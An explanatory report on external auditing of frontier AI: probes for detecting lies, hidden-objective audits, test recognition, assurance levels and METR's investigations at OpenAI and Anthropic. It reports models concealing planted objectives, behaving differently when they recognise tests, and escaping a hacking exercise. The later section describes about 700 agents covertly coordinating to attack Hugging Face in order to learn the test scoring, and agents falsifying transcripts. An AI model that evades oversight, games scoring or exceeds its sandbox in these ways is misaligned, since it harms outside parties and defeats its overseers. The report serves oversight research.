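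The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave each probe between 4 and 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough of the model's outputs. For discrimination audits like the ones New York City requires of hiring tools, many queries may be more useful than access to the model's internals.

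In the second task, the developer cheats by sending the model's answer to a different input. For example, a regulator might ask how a bank's model treated a rejected applicant, and the bank might send the model's answer for a similar applicant it accepted. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and made such swaps using nearby inputs that got the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

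Probes that received only the final answer stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping after about 100 per model. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard, so it shows more clearly that the answer belongs to somebody else. The activations in these tests were real but came from the wrong input. A developer who also fabricated the activations might be harder to catch.

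The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion weights (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). Each model answered simple true-or-false questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive the user. The probe had to identify the lies. On average, access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of replies from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for probes without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

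Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model's false denial that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model picks a wrong answer after the user states a harmful purpose, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more replies often made this problem worse. An auditor rarely knows in advance what sort of deception to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how the probes would perform in a real investigation.

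### When more queries can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues express these trade-offs as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, much as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) is the score an auditor can reach with access *a*, *n* queries and a probe of size *c*, the level curve for a score of 0.85 is the set of all combinations for which *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) = 0.85. If that curve contains one combination with shallow access and many queries and another with deeper access and few queries, an auditor can substitute queries for access and still reach 0.85.

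The table gives average scores on the lie task for the largest probe. The second column gives the target, which is the score with one hidden layer and only 100 replies. The other columns show how close an auditor gets to that target with the reply text and word probabilities alone.

| Model | One hidden layer, 100 replies | Word probabilities, 100 replies | Word probabilities, 1,000 replies | Word probabilities, 3,000 replies |
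|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.691 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.788 | 0.901 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.701 | 0.843 | 0.884 |

On Mistral, an auditor who sees word probabilities but no hidden layer scores 0.856 with 1,000 replies. An auditor who can read a hidden layer scores nearly the same, 0.849, with 100. Ten times as many replies make up for the missing layer at this level, but the multiple grows quickly at higher scores. The auditor with the hidden layer reaches 0.884 with 180 replies, and the other needs 3,000 to match that.

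On Gemma, it takes about 30 times as many queries to match the target, and on Llama even 3,000 fall slightly short. On Qwen, extra queries don't make up for the lack of internal access. An auditor with 3,000 replies scores 0.884, far below 0.983, and tripling the replies from 1,000 added only 0.041. A regulator who used Mistral to estimate how many queries could replace internal access would therefore be badly wrong about Qwen.

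These exact figures should not go into a regulation. The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and are far smaller than any commercial product. The simulated auditors learned from labeled examples, and a real auditor seldom has a set of known lies to learn from. Goyal and colleagues didn't test retraining, access to training data or documents, or an auditor who chooses each question based on the last answer. The hidden layers may also contain traces of the instruction to deceive, in which case the probes were partly detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

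Each score is also a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same resources, because a better method might get more out of them. The text-only probes were especially limited. Their input was a compressed count of the words in each reply, which was not enough to check whether the reply was true. Every lie in this task was a wrong answer to a simple factual question, and a person with an encyclopedia could have caught nearly all of them from the text. The probes with deeper access were also limited, because the researchers compressed the hidden layers. On Mistral, a simpler method scored 0.971 with one compressed layer and 0.994 with the same layer uncompressed. The true gap between levels of access could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. The finding that different audits need different resources is more reliable, because each task has a clear reason for it.

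### The search for a planted objective

Human auditors have also competed with different levels of access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers during training. They trained it further to conceal this when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it queries failed.

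Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only queries. The game shows that auditors with deep access can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, which was not obvious beforehand. It cannot show that queries are insufficient in general. It also cannot show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, because the successful auditors had both. The organisers cannot run it again with the same people because they now know the answer.

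Automated auditors can repeat the exercise many times. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box one that raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

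The agent often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, so a skilled person might have learned more from the same access. Sheshadri and colleagues also compared ways of examining the model itself. They did not give the agent the training data, which may have helped the successful human teams most. Their black-box tools need more control over the model's input than a public chat window gives.

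In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly when internal access adds something that questions cannot. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given its price and age. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and most other internal tools made no reliable difference. The advantage of gradient-based tools was about 10 points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the auditor saw more, much as in the lie task.

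A weakness of all these studies is that researchers planted the behaviour the auditors were looking for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can depend on how the researchers trained the model, and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Results also depend on which behaviour is planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box tools all helped an auditing agent find a planted racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding an age bias.

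### Models that recognise tests

Berglund and colleagues found that frontier models can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave more safely during it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

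Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time in ordinary use but 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of an auditor's questions as tests. The auditor will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%, less than a third of the true rate. Sending more queries will only bring the measurement closer to 0.28%.

Even with deeper access, an auditor faces the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Word probabilities show what the model is likely to write in the test, and activations show the computation that produces its output there. The activations may contain signs that the model recognised the test, but the auditor still has to work out how it would have behaved if it hadn't. Retraining can bring out a hidden ability, but the auditor then has to test the retrained model, which may also recognise the test. The developer's internal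 documents have the same limitation, because the results in them also come from tests.

Nobody knows how large the resulting error usually is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews research in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. In one study of open-weight models, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on their answers. Auditors can count how often a model makes such remarks, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats that count as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Records of ordinary use avoid the problem because they don't come from tests, but they contain users' private conversations, and the developer or deployer holds them.

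## Arrangements for giving auditors deeper access

An auditor who needs more access than a public chat interface provides has to agree terms with the developer or persuade a regulator to order access. The terms determine who gets access, what they can see, how long they have and how the company protects its confidential information. They also affect how much confidence a clean audit report deserves.

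### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a single system at AAL-1 to continuous verification of a company at AAL-4.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current auditing practice. Auditors at this level examine a particular system for a limited period and rely heavily on information from the company. A good result can support a claim such as "this version refused our requests for help with a biological weapon", but it cannot rule out that the company withheld an embarrassing internal result or that a model used only by its staff is dangerous.

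At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. If a developer says it delayed a release until its safety staff had signed off, the auditor might read the sign-off and interview the person who gave it. The auditor could still be misled if staff kept the real argument out of the records and gave a matching account in interviews.

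AAL-3 auditors would take still fewer of the company's statements for granted and would cover the full range of its systems, procedures and risks. Deceiving them would be harder, but a determined company might manage it. Only AAL-4 auditors could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. For example, they might have to establish that the company was not secretly training a second model.

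Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and want companies to run early trials. At every level, they want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when any of them stops holding. In the methotrexate example, the developer's April update would have suspended a clean finding from March until somebody checked the new version.

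An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, not what they found, but a company could still advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a grade. Higher levels also expose more of the company's secrets. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents that the auditors cannot read. A summary protects secrets better, but the auditors must then rely on an AI system whose mistakes they may be unable to detect.

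Outsiders can currently get beyond the public product in four main ways, which differ a good deal in who controls them.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they see | For how long | How the company's secrets stay protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by invitation | Evaluators the developer picks | A model, often before release, and selected documents | Usually a period around a release | The developer shares as little as the task needs |
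| Embedded evaluation | Evaluators under an agreement with the developer | In the fullest version, roughly what an employee sees | Ongoing | Evaluators publish conclusions and leave out confidential detail |
| Questions about usage data | Research groups the developer picks | Categories and percentages, never conversations | One study | Software combines the data, and the developer reviews the results |
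| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers a national regulator approves | The data named in the regulator's request | A period tied to the project | The regulator sets conditions and hears the company's objections |

### Matching precautions to the kind of access

Developers often object that an outsider could leak or lose something valuable. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gathered evaluators, developers and security specialists to work out which losses are plausible under each kind of access. Google supported the project. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers into seven categories. Someone could steal the model, or reconstruct its abilities, for instance by training another model on its answers. An evaluator could tamper with the model or find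 a way past its safeguards that later spreads. People could expose data by accident, someone could steal an evaluator's password, and access could outlast the job it was meant for.

The taskforce rates the severity of each danger for six types of access, which range from sending queries to handling model internals, training data and the computers. A developer can use these ratings to choose precautions that suit the type of access instead of refusing it. An evaluator who only sends queries cannot copy the weights, so limiting the number of queries may be enough. One who handles the weights might have to work on the developer's machines, with no way to copy files out. Hurel and colleagues also assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both, and recommend that access be no wider than the task requires and end on a set date.

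The taskforce also wants the industry to agree on common access tiers. This could prevent arguments between evaluators and developers over labels, such as whether fine-tuning counts as white-box access. It also proposes shared secure facilities, which would suit small evaluators that cannot afford guarded premises of their own. But a building holding several companies' secrets would be an attractive target, and a developer that refuses to let its weights leave its own network would get little use from it.

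The severity ratings are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts because there are few known incidents to count. They cover the risks of giving access but not the benefits, so a developer could cite a high rating to justify refusing access without estimating what the evaluator might have found.

Outside testing can also put third parties at risk. OpenAI describes a hacking exercise in which its models were supposed to attack a simulated network with no internet connection. Somebody had misconfigured the test environment, and the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic weakness, and operated it using login details it had found. Irregular, a firm that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations, investigated. A security plan written only to protect the developer's property would have missed the risk to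 the site's owners, who had no part in the test.

### Testing by invitation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, set out its members' view of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), before embedded evaluation became a public commitment. The paper describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its safety conclusions follow from the results. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also supply knowledge the company lacks. For example, a biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

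How much access an assessor needs depends on the task. Rerunning a test properly requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact questions and the scoring rules. Checking the company's reasoning may require only documents, though the forum concedes that these show how a safeguard was designed but give little evidence of how it performs under stress. In every case, the forum wants developers to share "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights.

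That rule is sensible when everyone knows what the job is. An assessor who reruns 400 medication questions doesn't need the weights. The rule works badly when nobody knows where the fault is, because the developer decides what the auditor needs and can judge only by what it already suspects. An auditor hired to confirm the methotrexate model's score on a medical exam would have received the exam, the answers and the scoring rules, but not the January spreadsheet.

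Developers also decide when auditors get access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. The laboratories tested these checkpoints for deception, hacking ability and how long the model could work on its own, among other things. This meant they could find dangerous behaviour before the model's public release. Testing a checkpoint shows what the model does at that stage, but evaluators need to see the training itself to learn how it produced that behaviour.

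### Evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff.

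Their main advantage over an invited tester is that they don't need to know in advance what to ask for. An evaluator who sits in on a planning meeting may hear that a release has been moved up by three weeks and wonder which tests were cut. She might hear about the methotrexate spreadsheet from an engineer over lunch. An outsider who submits a list of requests is unlikely to learn of either.

In October, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the public will not see everything the evaluators see because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing power,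 would help competitors. Readers therefore get an incomplete version of the evaluators' evidence and reasoning, and have to trust that the omissions don't change the conclusion.

This design need not add much security risk. If 500 employees can already read a company's training plans, six evaluators raise the number by about 1%, and the company can screen and monitor them as it does its staff. Protecting trade secrets is harder because good evaluators are scarce and work for several rivals. METR now has people in programmes at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That experience helps them recognise when one company's practices are unusually lax, but a careless remark could reveal one company's methods to another. Using separate teams for each company would reduce this danger, but METR would lose some of the ability to compare companies that makes it useful.

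Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees, but the comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. Bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator has only the powers her agreement gives her. American supervisors also had staff inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks still nearly collapsed. People who share an office with the staff they are checking may come to see risks the way the staff do. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would need months to learn how the company works.

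In September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company pays Accenture, the consultancy it brought in alongside METR, but says pooled or government money would be better. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A law could make evaluators' access harder to withdraw after a bad report.

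OpenAI has moved in the same direction with tighter limits. *OpenAI新举措*, a Chinese news report by 杨, describes the company's September plan to admit outsiders during training and evaluation as well as deployment. Until then it had usually brought them in just before a release. Lama Ahmad, who is responsible for OpenAI's external safety reviews, said evaluators might do the most sensitive work in the company's offices. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan came with four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. As with the 90-day period for reporting flaws, a delay makes more sense when assessors find a new way around the safeguards than when they find that the company skipped a test it had promised.

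OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. Its protocols cover the scope of each assessment, a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, settling disputes, and waiting periods meant to limit conflicts of interest. These are useful protections for both sides. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, and safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is pleased with the choice of assessors and agrees that the programme is not what Altman pledged (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He thinks it may well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,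 in which companies made a looser promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

An agreed scope makes it easier to protect secrets and may be enough for an evaluator to test one safeguard well. But it makes her much less likely to notice a problem outside that scope.

### Studying conversations that researchers cannot read

Records of ordinary AI use contain people's medical worries, legal troubles and unfinished code. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a way of letting outsiders study these records without reading them. A Stanford language technology lab, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR took part. Each group wrote its own questions and applied them to roughly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, or its coding tool.

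A researcher using the system writes a question, such as what sort of advice the user wants. Claude answers it separately for every conversation in the study. The software then groups the answers into categories and gives the researcher each category's name and percentage of conversations. The Stanford group used the system to find that more than half of the conversations involved people handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

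Anthropic could review the results only to protect users' privacy, its own confidential information and its safeguards, and to check accuracy. The agreements let the researchers publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described how users had got round its safeguards, fewer than 5% in each study, and told the researchers which ones and why. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data. Anthropic has released the combined figures from each project, so outsiders can reanalyse them but can't go back to the conversations.

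Mistakes are hard to catch for the same reason. The answers depend on how a researcher words the question, and Anthropic's own staff spend weeks rewording theirs. The outside groups could not do this, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat's users use chatbots more for casual and creative purposes than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

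Errors of this kind matter most for rare faults. Suppose 50 of the 250,000 conversations contain a dangerous dosing error, and Claude spots 45 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 295 conversations, only 45 of them dangerous, and report a rate nearly six times the true one. For a pattern that occurs in half of all conversations, the same error rates would give a figure of about 45%, which is close enough for many purposes. If Claude itself believed that patients take methotrexate daily, it could also make the dosing error in the conversation and then approve it in the study.

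The method is better suited to studying what people commonly do with AI than to finding rare dangers. Letting a few vetted people read a random sample of the flagged conversations in a secure room, with names removed, would fix much of this weakness. But it would mean giving up the promise that no outside researcher sees what users wrote, and other details can identify a person even without a name. The pilot was already slow and expensive, and Anthropic has not yet worked out how far it can expand it.

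### The European route through a regulator

In all the arrangements described so far, the developer decides who gets access. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a public authority decides. Researchers it approves can obtain internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or to children, and to assess what the companies do about them.

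A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for many American companies is Ireland. She can instead apply through the regulator in her own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that she can keep the data secure, and explain why the project needs the data she requests for the period she requests. She must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

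If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides. This is a fairer way to handle the trade-secret objection than a private negotiation, because the company has to justify the objection to the regulator. But the process takes time, and a researcher studying a chatbot may get her data after the company has replaced the model.

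Article 40 covers chatbots only in part. It applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. X is one of them, so a study of what Grok posts there can qualify. A stand-alone chatbot is covered only once the Commission has designated it or a part of it, such as its search function. ChatGPT's search feature is large enough, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it in 2025. Neither the small health app in the methotrexate example nor a model used only by a developer's staff would be covered.

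A legal right to access also has to be enforced. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Access to public data is a separate and simpler entitlement under the same article.

### What an incident investigator needs

An investigator brought in after an incident has to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI commissioned METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to do this after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, such an investigator needs the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

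An auditor studying an episode needs the same models that were involved in it, because a later version may not repeat the behaviour. The developer therefore has to keep the old models, including any internal versions it never released. The auditor can then rerun the episode and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of an instruction. Developers routinely give invited testers access to models, so this is the easiest request to grant.

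Investigators need complete transcripts because an extract shows only what the person who chose it thought important. An AI agent may try hundreds of actions before the one that does damage, and the early ones can show whether it misunderstood its task or knew it was breaking a rule. Percentages like those in Anthropic's usage study wouldn't show this. Because transcripts can contain customers' data and attack methods that work, it is reasonable to make investigators read them on site, but not to give them a summary instead.

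Interviews fill in what the records leave out, such as who saw the first warning and why nobody acted on it. An embedded evaluator is well placed to conduct them because she already knows whom to ask. Staff may be guarded if a lawyer or manager sits in, and an interview months after an incident tends to be less reliable than a message sent the same day.

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy over training data, which are valuable to rivals and may include private or copyrighted material. But an investigator can often investigate whether a model learned its behaviour from particular examples without having a copy of the data. She can write the searches, let the company run them, and read the matching passages on its premises. To check that the company has searched everything, she could ask it to search for a few passages she already knows are in the data. If the search misses any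 of them, it was incomplete, though finding them all would not prove that nothing else was left out.

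## Two outside reviews inside AI companies in 2026

OpenAI gave the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in nearly complete transcripts and let them question its staff. The researchers also needed to run the model that did most of the damage and study how training had shaped its behaviour, but they could do neither. In August 2026, while that work was under way, METR also began an eleven-week study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In both cases METR wrote the report, and the company could remove any non-public information from it.

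### Six days at OpenAI

In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI voluntarily brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, and METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, after their drafts raised questions about the data. METR took no fee, but the team used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

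The two sides agreed that the investigators could ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the hacking test contributed. The first six were close to items on a list METR had earlier published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another.

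The excluded topics matter most to whether something similar could happen again. The answer to the question OpenAI added was fairly favorable to the company. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat. That is a reasonable criticism of the test, but it doesn't explain why the models went as far as attacking another company.

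OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team saw were from 7 July onwards. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromising more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to look into either.

### What the investigators saw and could not check

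The team worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Until the third visit, the team had only about 285 of the transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for studying the attackers but reveals little about agents that read the messages and did not take part.

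After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. To test this set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The extra time also let them correct a mistake. They had thought a recurring term referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was a name an agent had given itself.

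An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun any part of the attack. Disabling the model was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI apparently kept an encrypted copy, so somebody could still do the reruns under tight security.

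The team also could not search OpenAI's systems, so it had to request each dataset and rely on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could have edited or deleted them. METR thinks it unlikely that they did. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. Every case the team found was a small, obvious test, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

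There was also too much material for three people to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, three people working full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. The team gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The copies made errors that the investigators missed for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets.

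The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not explicitly describe this as deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model would be a useful check. OpenAI could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, so that no competitor would see the transcripts.

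### What the outside report added to OpenAI's own

OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the outside investigation. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could use records from before and after the agreed dates, so its accounts cover events the investigators did not examine.

Investigators not employed by OpenAI read the agents' reasoning in detail. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They were looking for information about the scoring more than for answers to copy. The investigators also published estimates of how much data was missing and described their own analytical mistakes, which helps readers judge how much to rely on each finding.

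OpenAI had some control over how the team presented its findings. The team's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about the main model's training and use. METR states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. In response to OpenAI's comments, the team also corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

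METR also acknowledges in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their claims and conclusions. METR had made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of that earlier exercise, including an offer to let participants withdraw silently.

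The footnote does not identify the judgment calls. Concern for future access is unlikely to have changed the count of agents or messages, which OpenAI could check against its own records. That concern could more easily have affected which episodes the team highlighted and how severely it described them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI models. If this makes progress much faster, outsiders will have less time to examine each model before the next one replaces it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure the effect on the pace of progress at one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).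 That is more than seven times as many working days as the three investigators spent at OpenAI's offices.

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Some of the scores were for models Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

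Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A computer can grade these tasks, which include fixing a known bug. The team said that a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Part of the evidence is a score that combines the results of many tests. Anthropic's models improved on this score 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR.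 Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace of improvement rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

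Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR states at the top of the assessment that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, though METR could share the conclusions freely. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

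The redactions are especially harmful here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as the accuracy of its reporting, and another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different figure.

### A partial disagreement over risk

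On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the risk report in August and had also given METR a private version. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

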